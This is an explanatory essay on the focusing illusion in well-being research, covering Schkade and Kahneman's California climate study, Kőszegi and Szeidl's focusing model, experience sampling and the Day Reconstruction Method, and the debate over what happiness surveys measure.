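# The focusing illusion: how asking about something changes how much it seems to matter

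## What the focusing illusion is and how it works

The focusing illusion is people's tendency, when judging a whole, to give too much weight to whichever part of it they are paying attention to. Psychologists have studied it mainly through questions about happiness, health and quality of life, because people have to weigh many things to answer such questions but usually think of only a few when asked.

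Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978) found only small differences in life satisfaction between paraplegics and controls, and between lottery winners and controls. In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) treated the fame of this comparison as something to explain. Readers remember it because they expected paraplegics to be far unhappier, and lottery winners far happier, than they were. Someone who has never known a paraplegic and tries to imagine being one thinks of the wheelchair, staircases, hospital visits and everything the person used to do on foot, so the life looks miserable.

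Schkade, a management researcher, and Kahneman, a psychologist, called the error behind this expectation a focusing illusion. By their definition, someone who judges a whole object or category while attending to only part of it is likely to give that part too much weight relative to the rest. The definition isn't limited to happiness, but its main application is to changes in a person's life. Someone who is thinking about a possible change in a significant aspect of life will probably exaggerate its effect on well-being.

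People overweight a feature when its attention weight, the share it has in their judgement at that moment, is greater than its weight in the life of the person who lives with it. The illusion is the gap between the two weights, so its size depends on the feature as well as on the judge. Schkade and Kahneman concede in a footnote that the problem is less severe when people focus on things that really are important. Someone in constant severe pain may think about little else, so an outsider who thinks only about the pain will not be far wrong.

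### The judge and the person judged

Schkade and Kahneman distinguish the subject, whose life is in question, from the judge, who makes the prediction. The explanation covers what happens in the mind of each. The two may be the same person at different times, as when someone wonders how a new job would feel a year from now.

For the person living with a new circumstance, the central process is adaptation, the weakening of the circumstance's emotional effect as it becomes familiar. Schkade and Kahneman suggest that this happens partly because attention shifts. Once the situation is no longer new, a paraplegic will often, perhaps mostly, be thinking about things unrelated to paraplegia, such as a meal or a piece of gossip. *Would You Be Happier If You Were Richer?* (Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues, 2006) makes the same point about people who have recently become disabled, won a lottery or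 married. They surely think of their new circumstances many times a day at first, but later spend most of their time on things like breakfast and television.

On this account, a person can go on disliking something whenever they think of it and still have a good life, as long as they seldom think of it. Schkade and Kahneman found a pattern like this among students in the American Midwest, who rated their weather well below how Californians rated theirs but were no less satisfied with their lives.

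A person judging a paraplegic's life thinks about the paraplegia, because it is the only thing that sets this life apart from others and often the only thing the judge knows about it. The paraplegic's attention moves to other matters during the day, but the judge's stays on the paraplegia. The judge therefore gives a more or less accurate report of how bad paraplegia is to think about, but offers it as an estimate of how bad a paraplegic's life is.

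Schkade and Kahneman offered a small piece of evidence for this half of the explanation. They asked 119 students to estimate how often paraplegics are in good and bad moods, and whether they had ever known a paraplegic. Students who had never known one put bad moods at 43 percent and good moods at 32 percent. Students with a paraplegic friend or relative put bad moods at 20 percent and good moods at 53 percent. This large gap fits the explanation, since a friend sees the person's everyday life as well as the wheelchair. But it cannot separate the effect of attention from that of ignorance, because a friend also knows things about the person's moods that a stranger doesn't. Schkade and Kahneman's own interpretation, that the less people know about paraplegics the worse off they think they are, fits ignorance at least as well. The students also weren't randomly assigned to have such a friend.

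A study by Loewenstein and Frederick, which Schkade and Kahneman cite, avoids part of this difficulty because its participants judged their own lives. One group predicted how various personal and environmental changes would affect their well-being over the next decade. Another group assessed how matched changes had affected theirs over the past decade. The first group expected much larger effects than the second group reported. Ignorance about strangers cannot explain that difference. Faulty memory might explain some of it, and so might a failure to foresee adaptation, which is a different error from the focusing illusion, though the two usually occur together.

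The judge's picture also becomes less accurate over time. People usually evaluate outcomes as changes rather than states, so a judge who wants to know what it is like to *be* paraplegic is apt to imagine *becoming* paraplegic: the accident, the diagnosis, the first weeks. The picture may be fair for those weeks, since common sense suggests that newly paraplegic people do spend much of their time responding to what has happened to them. But the judge also applies it to the following thirty years. Schkade and Kahneman thought the same substitution might explain a finding by the psychologists Gilbert and Wilson that people greatly overestimated how long they would go on reacting to the denial of tenure or the end of a romance.

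The illusion also affects people who live with the circumstance in question. Kahneman and Krueger's group note that a general question such as "How satisfied are you with your life these days?" is likely to remind people of their status. A paraplegic who has not thought about paraplegia all morning may think of it when an interviewer arrives, and then judge their life with it in mind for the rest of the interview.

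### How people put an answer together

If people already had a settled judgment of their lives, they could report it to an interviewer, and what happened to be on their minds would make no difference. Survey researchers once assumed something close to this. Angus Campbell, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1981 that researchers who measure well-being assume that daily experiences add up to global feelings, that these feelings stay fairly constant, and that people can describe them candidly and accurately.

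Schwarz and Strack (1999), in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, argued that people form a life evaluation, meaning an overall judgement of their life, when they are asked for it. One of their reasons was that answers are unstable. When interviewers asked people the same question twice, the two sets of answers usually correlated at about 0.40, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, and the correlation did not exceed 0.60 even when both questions came within a one-hour interview. This is evidence against the idea that people consult a stable inner reading and report it faithfully, though it does not prove that they form their answers afresh, because bored respondents and coarse answer scales would also lower the correlation. Kahneman and Krueger's group similarly concluded that people do not know how satisfied they are in the way they know their height or telephone number.

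According to Schwarz and Strack, respondents who have to work out an answer rarely consider every relevant part of life. They search memory only until enough has come to mind for a judgement that feels sufficiently certain. Their answer therefore depends most on the information they find early in the search, which in turn depends on accessibility, or how easily a piece of information comes to mind when someone makes a judgement.

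Information comes to mind more easily the more recently and the more often a person has used it. Recent use makes it *temporarily* accessible. A student who has just been asked about dating, for instance, can still have it in mind when the next question is about happiness. Frequent use makes information *chronically* accessible, so it comes to mind whatever the interviewer has just asked about. Someone in the middle of a divorce will think about the marriage with or without prompting. Chronically accessible information keeps a person's answers somewhat stable from one occasion to the next, while temporarily accessible information makes them vary with the context.

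Schwarz and Strack concluded from this account that mentioning a topic can change an answer only if the topic would not have come to mind anyway, so a question about marriage should have little effect on the answer of the person in the divorce. They also concluded that any one piece of information has less influence as other information accumulates, particularly if the other information is extreme. A question should therefore affect a respondent with a pressing worry less than one with little on their mind. Schwarz and Strack noted that they had no data on this last prediction.

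Schwarz (2006), in *Mental Construal in Social Judgment*, linked the short search to the focusing illusion: people stop early, rely on what is most accessible, and so overestimate the relevance of whatever they are focusing on. He explained that they fail to discount it because they usually take the fact that it came to mind as a sign that it is relevant. People who notice that an earlier task prompted the thought may try to correct for it, but they cannot know what they would have said otherwise, and they often correct too far. Schwarz did not regard this process as a defect, because in daily life a situation often brings to mind what a person needs in it. It causes errors when the context is arbitrary, as the context of a questionnaire often is.

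Imagining the life of a paraplegic stranger is an extreme case of the focusing illusion. When people judge their own lives, their long-standing concerns compete for attention with whatever the interviewer has just mentioned. Someone imagining a stranger's life knows nothing about that person's job, friends or taste in television, so they may think only about the paraplegia.

Schkade and Kahneman gave a slightly different explanation. They held that people find it difficult or impossible to weigh what they are focusing on and what is in the background appropriately at the same time. They saw a related effect in how people assign more probability to causes listed individually than to causes grouped as "other". If the illusion came only from ending the search for relevant considerations too soon, people who were shown the rest of the life should judge it well, but if the limit is on weighing,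 they may judge it better and still give too much weight to whatever is in focus. Both explanations could be true, and the evidence described so far does not distinguish between them.

### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how much a shift of attention can do. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a life has ten aspects, among them health, work, friends and money, and that each has a weight of 0.1 in how the life goes. Nine of the aspects score 7 out of 10. Health is poor and scores 2. The life as a whole then scores

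(9 × 0.1 × 7) + (0.1 × 2) = 6.3 + 0.2 = 6.5.

With health at 7 like everything else, the life would have scored 7. Ill health costs this person half a point.

Now an interviewer opens with questions about health, or a stranger tries to imagine having the illness. Health's attention weight rises to 0.4. The weights still have to add up to 1, so the other nine aspects share the remaining 0.6, and the judged score is

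(0.6 × 7) + (0.4 × 2) = 4.2 + 0.8 = 5.0.

The apparent loss from ill health has risen from 0.5 to 2.0 because the weights have changed, even though every aspect has kept the same score. Health scores 2 and the other nine aspects all score 7, so the loss is always the weight on health multiplied by that five-point gap, and quadrupling the weight quadruples the loss.

The same arithmetic applies to good fortune. If nine aspects of a life score 7 and money scores 10, the life scores 7.3 at equal weights and 8.2 when money has a weight of 0.4, which makes wealth look four times as valuable as it is. If the feature in focus scores 7 like the rest, the total stays at 7 whatever its weight, so a judge can give it far too much attention and still reach the right answer. But people usually ask about features that stand out from the rest of a life, such as paraplegia or a lottery win.

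### A formal model from economics

In the example, the interviewer's questions raised the weight on health, and the figure of 0.4 was arbitrary. Economists want a rule for predicting where attention will go. In *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice*, Kőszegi and Szeidl (2013) proposed that people focus more on the attributes on which their options differ more. They cited Schkade and Kahneman's California study as an example, since climate is the most visible difference between California and the Midwest.

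Their model takes a person choosing from a set of options. Each option has several attributes, numbered 1 to K, and yields a certain utility uₖ on attribute k. What the option is really worth to the person is the plain sum of these:

U = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ + … (over all K attributes).

The person chooses as if maximising a different sum, in which each attribute carries a focus weight:

Ũ = g₁u₁ + g₂u₂ + … + gₖuₖ + … (over the same attributes).

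The weight on an attribute depends on its range, Δₖ, which is the highest utility that any option gives on that attribute minus the lowest. The focus weight is gₖ = g(Δₖ), where g is some function that always increases with the range. Kőszegi and Szeidl also assume that welfare depends only on U. The focus weights distort the choice but don't affect the life that follows it, because a person who has moved to California rarely thinks about the weather back in the Midwest. Ũ therefore corresponds to the judge in Schkade and Kahneman's account, and U to the subject.

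Kőszegi and Szeidl illustrate the model with a laptop. A buyer can pay $899 now or make 24 monthly payments of $39, which come to $936. Suppose that each payment hurts in proportion to its size, that the buyer does not discount the future, and that each month's payment counts as a separate attribute. Paying at once is better by $37. But the range on "today's payment" is 899, and the range on each later month is only 39. The buyer therefore chooses the instalments if

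g(899) × 899 > g(39) × 936.

Giving the large payment about 4 percent more weight per dollar than the small ones is enough to make the instalments more attractive. Kőszegi and Szeidl call this a bias toward concentration, in which people prefer a large advantage in one place to a larger total advantage spread thinly over many.

The bias disappears when the two sides of a trade-off are equally concentrated. If the buyer can pay either $899 now or $936 in a single payment a month later, the larger sum also has the larger range. Focusing then exaggerates the real advantage of paying now, and the buyer correctly does so. The model thus predicts when attention should lead people to choose badly, which the verbal definition of the focusing illusion does not.

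This framework applies to the patient from the worked example, again with invented numbers. A treatment would raise health from 2 to 7 but would take so much time and money that each of the other nine aspects would fall from 7 to 6.3. The patient would gain 5 points in health and lose 6.3 points across the other aspects (nine times 0.7), so refusing would be better. In Kőszegi and Szeidl's model, the patient accepts if the weight on a range of 5 is more than 26 percent higher than the weight on a range of 0.7.

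Kőszegi and Szeidl's model differs from the weighted average in two ways. In the weighted average, a question alone can raise an attention weight, even when someone is judging only one life. In their model, the weight depends on the range across options, so with a single option there is nothing to focus on. The weights in the average also have a fixed total, so more attention to health means less for friends and work, whereas in Kőszegi and Szeidl's model attention to one attribute takes nothing away from the others. The California study gives some support to their model on this second point, because students who rated someone in the other region gave climate more importance without giving other aspects less. However, importance ratings are only a rough guide to the weights people actually use.

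Kőszegi and Szeidl acknowledged that they knew of no direct evidence on the exact form of their central assumption. They cited the California study and a study of university dormitories by Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert. In the dormitory study, students' predictions of how happy they would be in a dormitory depended heavily on features that varied a lot between buildings, such as location, but not on features that varied little, such as social life. Residents' actual happiness did not follow that pattern. Both studies recorded predictions of happiness, so neither shows that people choose as the model describes.

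Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013) propose a rival formula in *Salience and Consumer Choice*, which assumes that an attribute of a product attracts attention when it stands out from that attribute's average level among the options. Price can therefore be salient for one wine but not for the one next to it, whereas Kőszegi and Szeidl's formula gives price the same weight for every bottle. Kőszegi and Szeidl acknowledged that the evidence could not settle which formula was right, and said they had picked theirs mainly because it made the weights easier to calculate.

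### Neighbouring errors

Several other errors produce answers that look like a focusing illusion, and people who design or read surveys need to tell them apart.

**Neglect of adaptation** is the closest error to the focusing illusion. A judge who neglects adaptation gets the feature itself wrong by assuming it will keep feeling the way it did at first. In *Objective happiness*, Kahneman (1999) treated the two errors as separate. He argued that people assess a state by the feeling of moving into it, and that they also exaggerate the weight of the new circumstance. In the worked example, suppose health really would have scored 0 on the first day of the illness and has recovered to 2 now that the patient is used to it. A judge can err by using the first-day score, the inflated weight, or both. The table gives the loss from ill health that the judge perceives in each case.

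| | Health scored at 2 (after adaptation) | Health scored at 0 (first day) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on health 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Weight on health 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The true loss is 0.5. Neglecting adaptation alone raises the estimate to 0.7, and the inflated weight alone raises it to 2.0. Together they raise it to 2.8, more than the 2.2 that adding the separate increases would give, because the errors multiply. The size of each error's effect depends on the invented numbers, but the errors are distinct whatever numbers are used. Reminding judges that people get used to illness therefore corrects only the score and leaves the weight inflated.

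The boundary is not sharp in practice, because shifting attention is one of the ways people adapt. Psychologists who study predictions of emotion use the term *impact bias* for the tendency to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect one's feelings. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) name *focalism* as one of its causes, meaning that people overestimate how much they will think about the event and underestimate how much other events will influence their thoughts and feelings. For example, a football fan imagining a win forgets the deadline at work and the car that needs fixing. Focalism is thus the focusing illusion in forecasts. The broader term also covers judgements about the present, such as a student's answer about happiness straight after a question about dating.

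**Anchoring** pulls a numerical estimate towards a number mentioned earlier. If an interviewer asks whether a paraplegic would rate life above or below 3 out of 10, and then asks for an exact figure, answers will tend to drift towards 3. This can happen even if the number is arbitrary, whereas a focusing illusion needs no number. Replacing the 3 with an 8 would separate the two effects. Anchoring would then push answers up, while the attention to paraplegia, which is the same in both versions, would still push them down.

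**Framing effects**, in the ordinary sense, are differences between people's answers to two descriptions of the same facts. Some frames work by shifting attention. Kőszegi and Szeidl discuss a seller who presents $39 a month as about $1.28 a day, and a friend who tells the buyer to think of the full $936. Either might change what the buyer treats as a separate attribute, and so change the choice. They acknowledge that their model leaves out such effects because it takes the list of attributes as given. Other frames have little to do with which feature is in focus, as when a surgeon speaks of survival rates with one patient and of death rates with the next.

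Framing effects and focusing illusions also require different evidence. To show a framing effect, a researcher only has to find that two descriptions lead to different answers, without knowing which answer is more accurate. Claiming a focusing illusion means claiming that people are wrong, so the researcher needs an independent measure of how much the feature matters in the lives of those who have it. A focusing illusion can also occur when there is no second wording to compare, because it is hard to ask what being paraplegic is like without mentioning paraplegia.

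### Two versions of a famous sentence

Many people know the focusing illusion from a single sentence, which has more than one version. Schkade and Kahneman ended their 1998 discussion by cautioning readers, "Nothing that you focus on will make as much difference as you think." In 2006, Kahneman and colleagues attributed to that paper a quotation that it does not contain. The quotation begins "Nothing in life is quite as important as you think it is" and then limits the claim to the time when you are thinking about the thing.

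The change affects the meaning. The 1998 sentence is about prediction. It implies that a move, a purchase or a haircut will disappoint the person considering it, or at least matter less than they expect. The 2006 sentence is about importance in general and is softened by the word "quite". Its closing restriction ties the error to the act of thinking, which fits the account of attention weights better. Both sentences begin with "nothing", which makes them broader than Schkade and Kahneman's footnote supports, since some of the things people focus on really are important.

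## Deciding what the answer is meant to measure

The worked example assumes that health had a weight of 0.1 in how the life went, but a survey researcher has no such figure. Before saying that people give health too much weight, the researcher has to decide what health is supposed to contribute to, and there are three main candidates.

The researcher may want to know what people would choose. Economists call this *decision utility*, a value they infer from choices and then use to explain choices. Or the researcher may want to know about experienced well-being, which is how people feel from moment to moment, averaged over time. In *QALYs versus Experience*, a lecture to health economists, Kahneman (2008) traced this idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain themselves. The third possibility is life evaluation, people's overall judgement of their lives.

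The same answer can be accurate for one of these targets and wrong for another. Kahneman described a study in which Xu and Schwarz asked American drivers how much pleasure they got from their cars. The answers correlated at 0.35 with the car's market value, but the drivers' reports of how much they had enjoyed that morning's commute had zero correlation with it. The general question therefore misled the drivers if it was meant to measure whether an expensive car makes driving to work nicer. It is still a reasonable way to find out how drivers regard their cars when they think about them.

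A researcher cannot measure one target and assume that the result holds for the others. Kahneman put the correlation between experienced happiness and life satisfaction at about 0.4, or perhaps 0.6 after allowing for measurement error.

### Measuring feeling without naming the circumstance

Researchers can measure experienced well-being without mentioning the circumstance they are studying. They ask people how they feel and what they are doing, then compare those who live with the circumstance to those who don't.

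The most direct method is *experience sampling*, in which a device prompts people at unpredictable times to record how they feel at that moment. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility in public policy* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes a study in which Loewenstein, Ubel and their colleagues gave handheld computers to healthy people and to kidney dialysis patients. The computers beeped at random intervals for a week, and the two groups recorded only slightly different moods. Such prompts need not mention kidneys, but patients who know why they were recruited may still think of their illness when the computer beeps.

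Kahneman and Riis explained in *Living, and thinking about it* that people can report how they feel now without having to retrieve and combine past feelings. Saying how a holiday went requires both, and people are prone to error at each step. Experience sampling collects reports of current feelings, but it is expensive and interrupts people all day, so some drop out and others never sign up.

Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues offered a cheaper substitute for experience sampling, the Day Reconstruction Method, in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004). They tried it on 909 employed women, and the results closely matched what experience sampling had already established.

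1. Participants write a diary of the previous day, dividing it into episodes such as eating breakfast, commuting or talking with friends. As *As cold as a fish*, a personality study that used the method, explains, they know that nobody else will read the diary. Its purpose is to bring back the whole day before they rate any of it, so that the memorable parts don't crowd out the rest.
2. They record when each episode began and ended, what they were doing and who was with them.
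3. They rate how they felt during each episode. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health lists twelve feelings in the method, four positive and eight negative, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 6.
4. The researcher averages the ratings, weighting each episode by its length.

If episode i lasted dᵢ hours and received the rating rᵢ, the duration-weighted mean is

(d₁r₁ + d₂r₂ + …) / (d₁ + d₂ + …).

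The table shows an invented day for someone with a colostomy, a surgical opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag.

| Episode | Hours | Happy (0–6) | Strongest negative feeling (0–6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washing and changing the bag | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Commuting | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Working | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Dinner with friends | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Watching television | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The weighted sum is 1 + 2 + 32 + 10 + 16 = 61, and dividing by 16 hours gives a mean happiness of 3.8. If changing the bag had been as pleasant as watching television, the mean would have been 4.0. On this measure, the colostomy lowered the person's happiness that day by only about 0.2 points, because the unpleasant hour was one sixteenth of the time awake. The calculation would also include any effect of the colostomy on work or dinner, through the ratings of those episodes.

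Kahneman's group also proposed a summary measure, the *U-index* (for "unpleasantness"), which is the share of time people spend in episodes where their strongest negative feeling is more intense than their strongest positive one. If happiness was the strongest positive feeling throughout the invented day, the U-index is 2 hours out of 16, or 12.5 percent. Kahneman gave averages of about 18 percent for American women and 14 percent for Danish women. He also estimated that the 10 percent of people who suffer most account for nearly 40 percent of all time spent suffering.

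The diaries can also suggest why a circumstance makes so little difference, without people having to estimate how happy it has made them. American women with a partner spent less of their time alone than women without one (15 percent compared with 28), but they also spent less of it with friends and other intimates (3 percent compared with 16) and more on compulsory chores. Kahneman thought this mixture of gains and losses explained why people are not much happier after marrying than before.

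### Why not ask people to do the averaging?

Kahneman distrusted people's own summaries of their experiences partly because of how they remember pain. In one study, patients rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. One man's examination lasted 8 minutes and another's 22, and the second man had more pain at every level of intensity. Yet the first man remembered his as worse, because it ended while the pain was severe. Across patients, the average of the pain at its worst and at the end predicted how they later rated the whole examination well, and duration made almost no difference.

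People's choices followed their memories. Volunteers held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. They held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, up to 80 percent picked the longer one, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

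That choice is hard to justify, but Loewenstein and Ubel described another study in which people had a good reason to give great weight to an ending. Respondents compared patients who spent their last 30 days in intensive care, some with better pain relief, more control over their surroundings, more say in their treatment or more support for their families. Three-quarters were willing, in at least one comparison, to shorten a healthy life to secure better care. The median trade was more than seven months of life for an improvement that lasted one month. This would be a mistake if the measure were a duration-weighted average of feeling, but Loewenstein and Ubel took it as evidence that people care about the shape of a life as well as the sum of its moments.

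### Is the extra weight an error?

Kahneman argued against relying on stated preferences because paraplegia affects people's mood only part of the time, whereas a valuation question keeps their attention on it. He thought healthy people's answers mainly expressed fear. In *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, Kahneman and Sugden (2005) argued that people's errors in predicting their feelings distort their preferences, and that measuring experience might avoid this problem. In *Interpretations Of Utility And Their Implications For The Valuation Of Health*, Dolan and Kahneman (2008) concluded that decision utility was unlikely to yield meaningful data about experiences, and that economists should develop more direct measures of experience.

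Some conditions still look severe under this argument. Kahneman named chronic pain, depression and loud noise as conditions that people adapt to poorly because they keep holding attention. Setting priorities by measures of feeling would therefore move these conditions up the list and paraplegia down.

Loewenstein and Ubel accepted that people often mispredict their feelings, but they objected to the premise that a circumstance can harm people only by making them feel worse. Paraplegics and dialysis patients report nearly normal moods, so a government that counted only moods would have little reason to prevent spinal injuries. Yet patients say they would make large sacrifices to be well. Loewenstein and Ubel suggested that patients also care about what they are able to do, about meaning, and about their obligations to other people. Someone who nurses a dying parent may be miserable for months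 and still not regret it. Adler (2013), in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, put the general point in terms of preferences, which can concern things outside a person's own mind.

If this is right, the time people spend thinking about something is a poor guide to its worth. Most people rarely think about being able to climb stairs, but they could reasonably give up a lot to keep the ability. When a question makes them think about it, they may be giving it the weight it always deserved.

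That defence doesn't apply to every answer people give on reflection. Loewenstein and Ubel also described an experiment in which people chose between two operations for colon cancer. Both cured 80 percent of patients without complications. The remaining 20 percent all died with the first operation, while with the second, 16 percent died and 4 percent survived with one of four complications, such as a colostomy or a year-long wound infection. Most people chose the operation with more deaths, although over 90 percent had said they preferred each of the complications to death. Most of those who chose it were going against their own stated preferences, so their choice was a mistake whether or not feelings are all that matters.

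### Current and former colostomy patients

People who have lived with a condition ought to know what it is like. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) tested whether this leads current and former patients to value life with a colostomy similarly in *Misremembering colostomies*. They surveyed 95 patients with colostomies and 100 whose colostomies had been reversed, restoring normal bowel function, by mail, and 567 members of the public online. All three groups rated their current quality of life. They also valued life with a colostomy through a time trade-off, which asks how much of their remaining life people would give up to live the rest in full health.

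Loewenstein and Ubel, who both worked on the study, reported that current patients were in similar moods to people without colostomies. But when these patients imagined having ten years to live, the median patient would give up 18 months, or 15 percent, to be rid of the colostomy. Former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, and about as much as members of the public who had never had one. Kahneman said the loss was twice as large in former patients' answers as in current patients'.

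Kahneman's side can argue that asking current patients about the colostomy made them focus on it, and that the 18 months of life they would trade away reflect that focus. Loewenstein and Ubel can answer that these patients knew what their days were like and still wanted their bowels back. The study cannot settle this, because either a focusing illusion or a reasonable wish for normal function would lead patients with ordinary moods to make that trade.

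The gap between current and former patients is harder to explain if we simply trust people's reflective answers. If the 18 months measured the worth of normal bowel function, people who had regained it should have given a similar figure. Smith and colleagues suggested that former patients misremembered their experience and relied on a theory of how a colostomy must have affected them. Kahneman attributed the gap to the patients' different starting points, since a current patient is considering a gain and a former patient is considering a loss.

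It is also possible that the former patients remembered correctly. A reversible colostomy may be worse to live with than a permanent one. Carnegie Mellon University's *Optimism* describes a study that followed new patients over time. Life satisfaction rose steadily among patients with permanent colostomies and fell among those waiting for a reversal. The former patients in Smith and colleagues' survey had all had reversals, so some may have had a worse time than the current patients were having. A survey of different people at a single point in time cannot rule this out.

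The comparison of well-being also has a weakness, because Kahneman spoke of mood, but Smith and colleagues described their measure as a rating of current quality of life. That is closer to a life evaluation than to experience sampling. The study that sampled dialysis patients' moods at random times over a week is better evidence that a serious illness can leave everyday mood nearly unchanged.

### Problems with measures of feeling

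Loewenstein and Ubel thought the most serious difficulty with measures of feeling was that people may adjust the scale to their situation. A patient who answers "5 out of 6" may mean that the day was good for someone on dialysis. To check for this, their group asked people with diabetes or emphysema, and people without these diseases, to rate 26 other circumstances, from dandruff to quadriplegia. The patients used the scale in much the same way as everyone else, but still rated their own illness as milder than healthy people did. This is reassuring, although the participants were rating the quality of life in described circumstances, not their mood at that moment.

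Patients might also say they are more satisfied than they are. Loewenstein and Ubel's group telephoned people with Parkinson's disease and told half that the call came from their clinic and half that it came from a university. Both groups reported the same average life satisfaction.

Reports of momentary mood may barely reflect some losses. A bereaved parent may have a normal average mood, interrupted by short spells of grief that a few random prompts a day will probably miss. The Day Reconstruction Method covers the whole day, but it depends on memory, so the worst and last moments of an episode may skew its rating. According to *Multi-Country Evaluation of Affective Experience*, the original version took 45 to 75 minutes, so researchers used it mainly with small convenience samples.

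Averaging ratings over time treats ten minutes of pain at level 1 as equal to five minutes at level 2, which is right only if level 2 is exactly twice as bad. Kahneman acknowledged that ratings meet this requirement only under very stringent conditions. The U-index relies on weaker assumptions because it only compares feelings within an episode, but it ignores how bad the unpleasant episodes were.

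Life evaluations may be more stable than Schwarz and Strack's account implies. Robinson and Klein (2018), in *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean*, found that they changed fairly little over time and were somewhat resistant to priming, and suggested that people who have often thought about their lives may simply recall an answer. They also cited studies that followed the same people for years, in which life satisfaction recovered after widowhood but seemed to fall permanently after disability. People may therefore adapt less fully to disability than the famous comparison of paraplegics and lottery winners suggests.

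### Choosing a target for a purpose

By the time of his lecture, Kahneman had given up the view that duration-weighted feeling was the measure of well-being. He favoured a "hybrid model", in which both living in a state and thinking about it matter. Loewenstein and Ubel also settled on a hybrid, and suggested how its parts might suit different decisions.

Experienced well-being suits a question about what daily life will be like. A patient deciding on bowel surgery should learn how people with colostomies feel from day to day, since the patient's own guess is likely to be too gloomy. Loewenstein and Ubel would leave the decision with the patient, who may have other reasons for refusing the surgery. Experienced well-being also suits a government that wants to find out where suffering is concentrated. Kahneman recommended looking first at mental illness and chronic pain.

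It is better to measure people's choices when a decision has to reflect everything they value, as in dividing a health budget, provided they know what they are choosing between. Loewenstein and Ubel proposed that governments assemble a random sample of the public, have experts explain how people in various conditions actually feel, and give the group time to deliberate. Kahneman was less willing to leave the trade-offs to respondents. He preferred to collect several measures and have policymakers take responsibility for weighing them.

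Life evaluation suits questions about how people regard their lives over the long run, such as whether disabled people become as satisfied as they were before their disability. In other cases, measuring one thing may not be enough. *Pain and Suffering Awards* (Ubel and Loewenstein, 2008) argued that courts should compensate injured people for lost abilities as well as for suffering. It proposed splitting the award into three judgements and giving each to the group most competent to make it.

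## Choosing who judges: people in the situation or people imagining it

A researcher can ask people who live with a circumstance about their own lives, or ask other people to imagine those lives. Schkade and Kahneman compared the two kinds of judge in their California study. They wanted to know how well people could predict how a change of climate would affect future generations, because such predictions may influence how urgent global warming seems. Nobody can survey future generations, so the researchers studied two regions whose climates already differ.

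### The California study

Survey firms recruited 1,993 students at Michigan and Ohio State in the Midwest and at the Los Angeles and Irvine campuses of the University of California. Each student was randomly assigned to fill in a questionnaire about either themselves or "a student with your values and interests" at one of the other universities. This wording encouraged students to imagine how they would feel at the other university, without dwelling on where their parents lived or what out-of-state students pay.

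The students rated the person's satisfaction with life overall and with 11 aspects of life, from −5 (extremely dissatisfied) to +5 (extremely satisfied). They also rated how important each aspect was to the person's well-being, from 1 to 5. Each student rated only one person, so nobody had to compare the regions. Schkade and Kahneman did that by subtracting the average rating for the Midwest from the average for California. The table shows some of the results, adjusted for demographic differences.

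| California minus Midwest | Students rating themselves | Midwestern students predicting | Californian students predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life overall | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Overall climate | 2.35 | 3.12 | 2.45 |
| Winter weather | 4.03 | 4.42 | 3.07 |
| Cultural opportunities | 0.10 | 1.27 | 2.12 |
| Job prospects | −0.13 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Personal safety | 0.55 | −0.93 | −0.69 |

Students in the two regions were equally satisfied with their lives, but both groups expected Californians to be more satisfied. They were roughly right about how much more Californians liked their weather, but wrong to think this would make much difference to life satisfaction.

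The weighted average from the worked example gives a rough idea of the size of the mistake. If climate were the only difference between the regions, its weight in the Midwestern students' predictions would be about 0.18, which is the life-satisfaction gap of 0.57 divided by the climate gap of 3.12. The same calculation gives 0.26 for the Californian students' predictions and almost zero (0.01 ÷ 2.35) for students' ratings of themselves.

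The figure of 0.01 has a margin of error of at least 0.2 points either way, because roughly 1,100 students rated themselves and their answers varied. California may therefore have a small real advantage, though probably not one of 0.6. The demographic adjustment also matters, because the California samples had far more Asian American students, who reported lower satisfaction in the two regions' combined data. But the unadjusted averages for white students were also nearly identical, at 2.98 in California and 2.95 in the Midwest.

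If attention caused the mistake, students should have rated climate as more important when they imagined life in the other region than when they imagined life in their own. They did, giving the five climate-related aspects an average importance of 3.28 for a student in the other region and 3.06 for a student in their own. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small for a five-point scale.

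Schkade and Kahneman also used a *mediation analysis*, which tests whether one difference can account for another. They first used a regression to predict the imagined student's overall satisfaction from the student's region. Region had a clear effect, with an F statistic of 26.6 (a value above about 4 would be unlikely to arise by chance). They then added the predicted satisfaction with one aspect of life, such as winter weather, to the regression. If the effect of region disappeared, students who gave the same rating for winter weather predicted about the same overall satisfaction for both regions.

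Adding winter weather cut the F statistic to 0.2. Adding overall climate, summer weather, outdoor activities or cultural opportunities also made the effect of region statistically insignificant. The effect remained significant after adding natural beauty, job prospects, academic opportunities or social life. Adding personal safety raised the statistic to 40.8. The students thought California was less safe, so controlling for safety increased its estimated advantage.

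Surprisingly, residents of the two regions were about equally satisfied with their cultural opportunities. Schkade and Kahneman accepted that Los Angeles offers more than Ann Arbor or Columbus, but thought this mattered less in students' lives than other people imagined. Residents often visit their local attractions only when guests come to stay.

### Stereotypes, halos and standards

A mediation analysis cannot show that thoughts about the weather produced the predictions. Students who already believed that Californians were happy might therefore have rated their weather, concerts and job prospects more generously. Schkade and Kahneman acknowledged that this halo effect, in which a good general impression spreads to particular features, might have influenced some of the ratings. It would explain why students expected better job prospects in California even though residents reported no such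 advantage. But a general halo should also have raised California's safety ratings, and students in both regions expected California to be less safe. The Californian students also expected people to be more satisfied with natural beauty in the Midwest.

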